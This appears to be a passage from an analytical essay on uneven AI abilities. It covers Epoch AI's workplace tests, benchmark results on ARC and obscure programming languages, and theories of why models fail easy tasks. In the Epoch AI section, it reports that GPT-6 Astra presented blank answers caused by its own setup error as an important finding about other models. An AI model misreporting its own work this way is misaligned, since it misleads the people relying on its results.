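Under Kremer's multiplication, steady improvement could produce this apparently sudden leap. If a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one 74% of the time, it will pass about 5% of projects. At 92% per requirement, it will pass about 43%. For the same reason, a score near zero in 2025 didn't mean that models could do almost none of the work.

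Better tools may account for some of the rise. Models in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham noted that even after an upgrade, models on one setup couldn't run Photoshop and had to use a less capable substitute. On another setup, they had to generate videos with a separate model that was bad at rendering text. A human designer without Photoshop would struggle too. But the upgrade was already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4%, so it can't explain the later rise to 41.3%.

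The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job, including finding the client, agreeing on the brief and gathering the files. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score well on such benchmarks to change professions more than replace them, with people spending less of their time producing work and more planning, delegating and checking.

### Epoch AI's own work

Researchers at Epoch AI have tested models on tasks from their own jobs. In February 2026 Anson Ho picked three tasks, mostly from his own work, for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and models failed all three. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger test that followed in October, with 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as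 much context as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

Epoch AI graded the results against a list of things it would expect from its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the items on average. They warn that this doesn't mean models can do 65% of the work, because the missing items may be the hard ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission.

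Some of the failures would be surprising in a human researcher. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A person who could design and program the experiment would normally wonder whether a mistake in the setup had caused so many blank answers.

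*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra had been far more consistent than Fable 5.2 on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. Neither the index nor the exam would have helped an employer choose between them for this work.

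In the research tasks, Hong found three related weaknesses:

- Models reused existing ideas.
- They relied on their first attempts, where a researcher would usually try several approaches and drop the worse ones.
- They had trouble picking out the key findings from everything they had produced.

Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its draft may not solve the problem. People also tend to value their own work more than others do. In a 2012 study by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, people who had folded origami bid an average of 23 cents to keep it, while others bid 5 cents for the same pieces. But the people who folded the origami were beginners, and a professional who couldn't recognise a colleague's better work would have trouble keeping a job that required that judgment.

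No model passed any task in the October results, but before publishing them, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing everything that remains. The average scores and the list of removed tasks are therefore better guides to progress than the number of tasks passed.

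Results for AI research are similar, and have a similar selection problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This is only one comparison, and the paper was a published success, so most human researchers trying to improve on existing methods would probably fall short of it too.

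### One user's account of taste and judgment

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, tried Fable 5.2 on several large projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks its remaining unevenness is mostly in taste and judgment, no longer in simple errors.

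For one project, Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which local governments were about to fund water and park projects. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before Fable could run the business, so the test covers planning and research but not selling, which is the part most likely to go wrong.

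In another project, Fable recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was a dull course website with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the poems' rhythm and wording with great confidence, but didn't consider what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't found any of them itself.

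This is one experienced user's account of projects he chose himself, with no human competitor and no scoring. His view that simple errors are no longer the issue also conflicts with Fable 5.2's results on pictures in Humanity's First Exam. He may see few such errors because his projects are mostly text and code, where the model is more reliable.

### Skill, context or instructions?

Mollick isn't sure whether the problems with the Auden course came from a difference in taste, his own failure to specify what he wanted, or a weakness in the model. He had asked for something "fun and engaging" that would teach poetry without punishing the student, and the first version was a slog, so unclear instructions don't explain that problem. They are a more plausible explanation for the game with the bells, because "beautiful" can mean many things. They don't explain the missing brewing theme, which the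 client had asked for.

Missing context is a more plausible explanation in Epoch AI's tests. Its staff have spent months learning what their readers already know and which findings their colleagues would consider important, and a new employee's context doesn't include all of this. The one task on which models matched a contractor fits this explanation, because contractors also work without much inside knowledge. But that result would fit equally well with Epoch AI expecting less of contractors.

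But some of the clearest failures did not come from a lack of context. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, and it still produced a chart with far too much on it, while a staff designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra had access to its own settings and to the blank answers. These models could make charts and run experiments, but they were poor at seeing what was wrong with a draft.

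The quick repairs to the Auden course support this reading. If Fable had been unable to make an enjoyable website, telling it the first one was boring wouldn't have helped. Fable was a little like Gick and Holyoak's students, who had read the story they needed but didn't think to use it until someone gave them a hint. A client who has to give the hint is still doing part of the job, and has to be able to recognise a bad draft.

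People learn to judge their own work partly by watching others judge it. The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 1989 that students can improve on their own only once they have a standard similar to their teacher's and can check their work against it as they go. Traditional training often teaches the standard before the hardest skills. The anthropologist Jean Lave found that apprentice tailors in Liberia started with buttons and hems on nearly finished clothes and learned to cut the cloth last. By then they had handled many good garments and knew how a badly cut piece would affect the result.

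Epoch AI's tests gave models one attempt per task and no feedback. This is a fair test of whether a company can delegate a task without supervision, but it compares models that are new to the work with people whose earlier work has already been corrected. A new employee whose first chart is heavily corrected will usually do better on the second. To separate inexperience from lack of ability, Epoch AI could give the same tasks to skilled outsiders under the same conditions, then give both groups one round of comments and see whether each group improves on the next task.

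## Causes of the difference, tested against the cases

Epoch AI's staff had done their jobs for months and every model was new to the work, which may explain part of the gap. But inexperience can't explain why a model miscounts mugs, because people don't need on-the-job training to count them. Researchers have proposed several other causes of jaggedness. More than one could be right, but each would cause failures in different places.

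### Rare skills come late

One proposal is that models first learn whatever is common in their training data, which may have little to do with what people find easy. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a mathematical theory on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given one or doesn't.
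2. A model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The skill ranked k in usefulness comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number.

A model learns a skill once its training data contain enough examples that call for it. The rate at which errors fall as models grow implies that a is about 0.083 in one family of open language models. With that value, and an invented threshold of 1,000 examples per skill, the theory gives these figures:

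| Rank of the skill | Share of examples that use it | Examples needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.65% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 22 million |
| 100,000 | 0.00003% | 3.3 billion |

Suppose, again with invented ranks, that solving quadratic equations is the 1,000th skill and naming the third word from the end of a sentence is the 100,000th. Almost anyone would find the second easier, but a model needs about 147 times as much data to learn it, because the formula has no term for how hard a skill is for people.

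Missing skills of this kind are also easy to overlook, because each comes up so rarely that it barely affects the average error. In the theory, doubling the data nearly doubles the number of skills a model learns but reduces the avoidable part of the average error by only about 5%.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task where every skill was equally difficult. In each of 500 subtasks, a small network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether three particular digits included an odd or an even number of ones. Only the frequency of the subtasks differed. Larger networks and those trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one fairly suddenly.

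The evidence from real language models is weaker. For some words, the error dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a word that depends on a single skill. For most words, it fell at several sizes. Either most words need several skills or models don't learn in separate steps, which the researchers call their riskiest assumption. They also sorted 10,000 word predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but doesn't support it much.

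Later work has changed some details of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that it is accurate about the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly models improve with more training steps. The paper offers an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, starting each as the last finishes, so they reach rare skills sooner. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to cases where developers run short of text, and assumes that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. If that is right, developers who want a model to learn a rare skill have to find or write new examples of it.

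### Common answers and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for effects of frequency in tasks where it should be irrelevant. They describe a language model as a system that developers trained to predict internet text and then put to other uses. They expected the original purpose to leave traces, much as people get back pain partly because their ancestors walked on four legs. Their prediction was that accuracy would depend on how common the task, the correct answer and the input are. GPT-4 bore this out:

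| Task | What varied | Common | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it gave a fluent but wrong answer about the apocalypse. A person with the alphabet written out would find the two shifts about equally easy.

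This is good evidence because the researchers estimated how common things were without looking at the model's mistakes. Otherwise, anyone could explain a failure afterwards by assuming the task was rare.

Reasoning models are less sensitive to frequency. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It was 99.9% accurate at making acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the usual first letter. But a gap reappeared on harder tasks. The model was much better at sorting words that all began with *i* into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

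Reasoning probably helps by breaking a rare task into common steps. A model trained on few examples of a shift of 12 can still count 12 places through the alphabet for each letter. This might also explain why extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with rule-following than with pictures. The effect of frequency on easy text questions may now be small, because GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on mathematics and rule-following in Humanity's First Exam.

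### A puzzle solver that can't stop

Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle shows the effect of training data clearly, because he chose all of the data himself. He generated a million random boards, had a program solve them, and trained the model on the solutions. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards, it played exactly the moves the program would have played.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution, and it failed. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. In both cases it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

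The reason is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards probably included none. People learn to finish nearly solved boards before they learn to solve scrambled ones, and anyone who can solve a scrambled board can also finish one that is nearly done.

The training data did contain nearly solved boards, however, because every one of the million solutions passed through a board one move from the end. The model had just never seen such a board at the start. Apparently, it matters how often a skill comes up in a particular setting, not just how often it comes up overall. This fits the results of Humanity's First Exam, where models often failed one variant of a question and passed the other three.

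A commercial model trains on far more varied data than Bhatia's model did, and adding some easy boards to the training data would presumably fix his model. But a developer would first have to realise that those boards were missing.

### How far frequency goes

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tried a similar test on much larger models, using 80 programming problems that the best models could all solve in Python. No model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of five obscure languages. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under a language called Brainfuck and 125 under Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, even with the manual and up to five attempts with error messages.

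Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that these languages are awkward by design. No human programmers took the test, and a good Python programmer might also struggle to write in Whitespace. The low scores therefore reflect some mixture of rarity and difficulty.

Models also do things nobody has done before, which is an obvious objection to the frequency explanation. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wasn't in Claude's training data. A defender can reply that a new proof combines many familiar steps, and that models now get a lot of practice at checkable problems. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone decides in advance what counts as one skill and how common it is. McCoy and colleagues did this for ciphers, but nobody seems to have done it for counting objects in pictures, where the input format is a competing explanation.

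Frequency in the training data does explain several other findings. ChatGPT did no worse on school problems that people found hard than on the rest, as we would expect if human difficulty has no direct effect on its performance. Models from different companies, trained on similar text, tend to fail the same questions. But a model trained on examples of a skill won't necessarily use it well, as GPT-4's chess showed.

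### Short lives and a shared childhood

All this explains only the models' side of the difference. Tom Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces several features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Life is short, so people have to learn from few examples, which requires strong expectations about what the world is like. Each person has only one brain, so people break problems into parts and choose what to attend to. They can't copy knowledge directly between brains, so they rely on language and teaching.

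AI developers can relax all of these limits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much. Developers can also add processors, and it takes them only minutes to copy everything a model has learned.

Griffiths's argument fits the human cases well. Chess masters use chunks to work around a short-term memory that holds only a few items. Violinists specialise because they don't have time to master several demanding fields.

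*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how limited memory affects language. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to remember that "holds" goes with "man" and "are" with "keys". People find this harder as more words separate each pair. After seeing two examples, a large language model outperformed people on almost all sentences of this type, probably because it keeps access to every earlier word. But keeping access to all earlier input isn't always an advantage. In another experiment, people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded after being shown a picture. People mostly ignored the picture, but it affected the models' ratings.

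People also inherit a good deal. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found that five-month-old babies looked longer at a screen that seemed to pass through a solid box than at one that stopped at the box. The babies apparently expected solid objects to block each other before anyone could have explained this to them.

Practice matters at least as much. Karen Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers at play averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Karen Wynn found in 1992 that children who already know some number words take about another year to learn how counting shows how many things there are. Adults find counting mugs easy because they learned this at the age of three.

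Future mathematicians, doctors and violinists all go through this before they specialise, which is probably the main reason we can assume a human expert has the simpler skills. Those skills didn't come from the expertise, as S.F.'s ordinary memory for consonants suggests, and there is no reason to expect a model to get them that way either.

The childhood experience that people share doesn't predict which easy tasks a model will fail, though, and it isn't the only way to learn those tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is highly consistent on easy questions about pictures without that experience.

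### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their working lives. Most deployed models don't change their parameters, so whatever a model works out in one conversation is lost unless some software saves it. In 2025 *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 on ten abilities, and its only zero was for storing long-term memories.

Updating a model as it works is possible but risky. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. With the passages hidden, it answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. A company that updated its model this way every day would have to keep checking what the model had forgotten.

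Work in 2026 suggests that models can adapt a great deal without any change to their parameters. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, returned to four of the obscure languages. This time each model could save files in a workspace and run its programs before submitting them. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) gives the average share of problems solved:

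| Model | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

Without the workspace, GPT-5.4 never solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program, so a model can work in a language it knows and have its program produce the obscure code. This is a clever way around a gap in training, and one many human programmers would use. But the model hasn't learned to write the obscure language directly, and it would start from scratch next time unless someone kept its files. Kimi K2.5's low score also shows that a workspace does little for a model that can't use it well.

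If jaggedness arises because models don't learn after training, they should fall furthest behind in jobs that depend on inside knowledge. Epoch AI's results fit this only in part, because some of the clearest failures didn't come from missing context. The explanation doesn't account for the failures on clocks and mugs at all, since people get these right without any recent learning. An employer could test the explanation more directly by comparing a model with the same employees in their first week and again after six months.

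### How training divides its effort

Frequency in the data is one influence on what a model learns, and the choice of training goals is another. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, put both into one theory. Each training update changes the parameters a little, and this improves some abilities more than others. They define an ability's share of the effort in an update as follows:

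share = size of the change in this ability / total size of the changes in all abilities

These changes are estimates based on the slope of each ability at that moment. The theory then makes three assumptions:

- Abilities change smoothly as the parameters change.
- No update makes any of the abilities worse.
- The improvement in an ability is roughly proportional to the effort it gets, within fixed limits.

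From these they derive a lower bound on jaggedness:

variance of the gains ≥ α² × variance of the effort − a small error

Here α is the least improvement that a unit of effort can bring. Their measure of jaggedness is the variance of a model's gains since the start of training, which, unlike J, involves no comparison with people. Their second theorem is that, with a fixed training budget, more effort on one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities have enough in common for work on one to help the rest.

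The central claim is nearly true by definition, because the shares of effort are calculated from the improvements. The proof also has a gap, because its assumptions allow uneven effort to produce no jaggedness. For example, if one ability gets twice as much effort as another, but at a stage of training when effort is half as effective, both improve equally. The second assumption also rules out forgetting, which is common in real training.

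The theory is more useful for its predictions, none of which Shu and Wei tested. If they are right, uneven effort early in training should predict later jaggedness better than a model's size does. Making a model larger without broadening its training goals should leave it jagged. Adding a training goal for a neglected ability should revive that ability, and something like this happened when direct training on logic puzzles raised scores that mathematics training had barely moved.

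Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, used a controlled experiment to test the related idea that a network learns only as much as its goal requires. Very small networks were given a series of boards, each with numbers in five slots, and trained to predict what kind of board would come next. The answer depended on the total in slot 1 and on earlier boards, and the other four slots were irrelevant. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal activity 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10% of the time. A person who can add up the numbers in one slot can add up the others too, because they learned addition at school.

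The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but their probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points on sequences that Tsiokos built to be difficult. When he gave a network a component that already calculated every total exactly and then trained the network on prediction, a single update made the component inexact. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

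Uneven effort is a good explanation for some cases that frequency and checkability don't cover, such as models' weakness at chess and the relative strength of Claude models at agentic coding. In both cases the evidence is indirect.

### Is jaggedness just distance from people?

Jaggedness may not need much explaining if it appears only because AI is measured against people. People would look very uneven too if they were measured against a chess engine. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general "in any meaningful way". In their view, evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and people believe they are general because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess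 compared with a computer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. They want researchers to stop treating human breadth as the goal and aim for systems that quickly learn to outperform people at important tasks.

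They are right that people aren't universal, but this doesn't make people and models equally uneven on the tasks anyone cares about. Carlsen's weakness against computers reflects the level of his best skill, not how uneven his skills are. The theorem covers all conceivable problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, so it has little bearing on the work people want done.

Some of the unevenness in models is also visible without comparing them to humans. Every long solution to the 15 puzzle ends with a board one move from finished, so a solver that can find the long solution but not the one-move solution is uneven by the logic of the puzzle. An illegal chess move is an error no matter who plays it. GPT-4o chose a word to complete a rhyme and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that unevenness also matters in practice,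 because a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

Using human difficulty as the standard matters more when comparing different kinds of task. We notice the contrast between AI performance at counting mugs and at proving theorems because people find counting mugs so much easier, though it has no logical need to be.

### Causes and cases

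In this table, "yes" means a cause predicts the main finding in a case. "Partly" means it predicts some of the finding or the evidence is indirect. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Case | Data frequency | Human limits and childhood | No learning after training | Uneven training effort | Human yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
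| Practice with feedback | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Transfer and forgetting | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Correlated test scores | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Medical examinations | Unclear | Partly | No | Unclear | No |
| Easy questions | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Whole jobs | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No |

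## Whether the difference is shrinking

The proposed causes of jaggedness lead to different forecasts for it. If models learn rare skills late, more training data should gradually supply the ones they lack, but a skill that is poor because no developer trained it may stay poor until someone does. Checking these forecasts requires defining carefully what counts as shrinking.

A model's weak spots can improve without its spread narrowing. Among the invented models tested on mathematics and clock reading, Model C read clocks better than Model A, but its J was higher because its lead in mathematics was larger. The spread can also narrow without the order of easy and hard tasks becoming more human. Suppose a later Model D scores 95 in mathematics and 85 in clock reading, where people average 40 and 90. J falls from Model C's 2.75 to 1.50, but Model D still does worse on clocks than on mathematics,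 while people do better on clocks.

The reason for a change matters too. Developers can scale a model up with more computation and data, which might improve performance on every task, or they can train it on the weak task. If most of the gains come from targeted training, models will improve where people notice weaknesses and keep their other weaknesses.

### Puzzles that people find easy

ARC, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, provides one of the longest records of a weak spot in AI. Chollet wanted to test reasoning on problems that nobody could prepare for. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe puzzles that usually show about three pairs of coloured grids, where the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets another starting grid and has two attempts to draw the grid that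 the rule produces.

For example, every starting grid might contain several closed outlines, and every result might show the same outlines with the largest one filled in. The solver has to notice that size matters and that colour and position don't. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers.

People find the puzzles harder than their reputation suggests. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average individual score as 60%. People take about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the original version.

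In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on its puzzles, which the designers considered too low to be meaningful. By November 2026, ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, with the best models from Google and Anthropic within two points of it. These models did far better than the average person.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released a third version in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

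The score depends on how many actions a model needs:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needs / actions the model needs)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

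These rules make low scores look worse than they are. A model would score about 0.4% if it finished the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as people, and then got stuck. The best model in March scored 0.5%, so models may have been finishing many of the opening levels.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
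| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% figure is ARC Prize's, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

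The two setups differ in how much of a model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them, and once the record grew too long it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

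The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup because it treats every company's models alike. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models with each other, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people, unlike models in the standard setup, remember their plan from one key press to the next.

The choice of setup mattered even more for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. With reasoning switched off, its score on the standard setup rose to 35.2%, perhaps because it then did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the setup kept. Either way, much of the apparent weakness at learning games was due to poor note-taking.

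On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed.

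### What targeted work contributed

Scaling up pretraining did very little for ARC scores. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, yet most AI approaches to the original puzzles still scored below 20%. Scores improved when developers changed their method and trained models to reason at length before answering. This training also improved performance in mathematics and programming, so it doesn't count as training specifically for ARC.

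Targeted training probably contributed too. A program can check an ARC answer, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or link any number to a colour, but the model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. So its training data included ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising because hundreds of them are public, but how much they helped is unknown.

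Specialised systems provide better evidence that targeted work can raise scores substantially. Chollet and colleagues describe one with 7 million parameters, far fewer than language models have, that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, compared with 3% for o3. They also report that software built around Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while increasing the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

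ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entries must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. One entrant's system, built around an open model from Alibaba, scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system tried short batches of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

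But special preparation doesn't always carry over to other games. Researchers wrote software to help models with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a further one. Near-perfect results on the public games are also hard to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games and may have trained on material about them.

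GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize keeps private and deliberately made unlike the public ones. OpenAI could still have trained it on many games of its own, and outsiders can't check. ARC Prize's results hint that puzzle practice alone isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from differences in setup, which the results table doesn't list.

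The cleanest test of targeting uses a task that no developer knows about. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions a set of puzzles from an undisclosed game. Models have been getting better at these puzzles, although it seems unlikely that anyone trained them on the game. On a large programming benchmark, models also do nearly as well in rarely used languages as in common ones. Some improvement therefore spreads to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI is less sure that it spreads to tasks further from the training data, especially ones that are hard to check.

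Chollet and colleagues argue that models reason well only where their training covered the subject and a program can check the answers. They think human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. This contrast is too strong, since even experienced doctors reason well about one case and badly about the next, depending on what they know. But if Chollet and colleagues are right about models, companies will fix the models' weak spots in whatever order they find it worth paying to do so.

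### J between two generations of Gemini

The ARC scores show weak spots improving. To see whether the spread is narrowing, we need the strong spots as well, and J includes both. Morris and colleagues calculated it for two generations of Gemini:

| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

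They take this to mean that Gemini is becoming smoother. The puzzle score did rise much more, by 1.49 human standard deviations compared with 0.30 in mathematics. But the mathematics score had little room to rise, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within about half a standard deviation of full marks, while on the puzzles it was 2.6 standard deviations below full marks. Almost any large improvement would have lowered J, even if Gemini's mathematical ability had grown faster than its puzzle ability.

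The same ceilings stop J from falling much further, because full marks on both tests give a J of about 0.47. The leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. If they also get full marks on AIME, their J is about 0.50, and it will stay there however uneven their abilities are on harder problems.

The human average of 64.2% comes from *H-ARC* (2024), which gave people three attempts at each puzzle, whereas models get two. With two attempts, people averaged 60.2%. Using that figure with the same standard deviation lowers J to about 1.42 for the older model and 0.82 for the newer one, so the size of the fall hardly changes.

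Two tasks are far too few to show whether the difference is shrinking, and Morris and colleagues intended them only to illustrate the method. The decline in Krakauer's first component doesn't show this either, because the component is based on correlations between models' scores, which don't depend on how well people do.

### A longer list of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a longer list of ten broad abilities from the tradition of Carroll's hierarchy. A model gets up to 10 points for each ability, where 10 means it matches a well-educated adult. The total, out of 100, is its AGI score.

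GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at 0. The standard deviation across the ten abilities therefore rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1, even though most of the weak spots improved. This widening is the opposite of what the two Gemini scores suggest.

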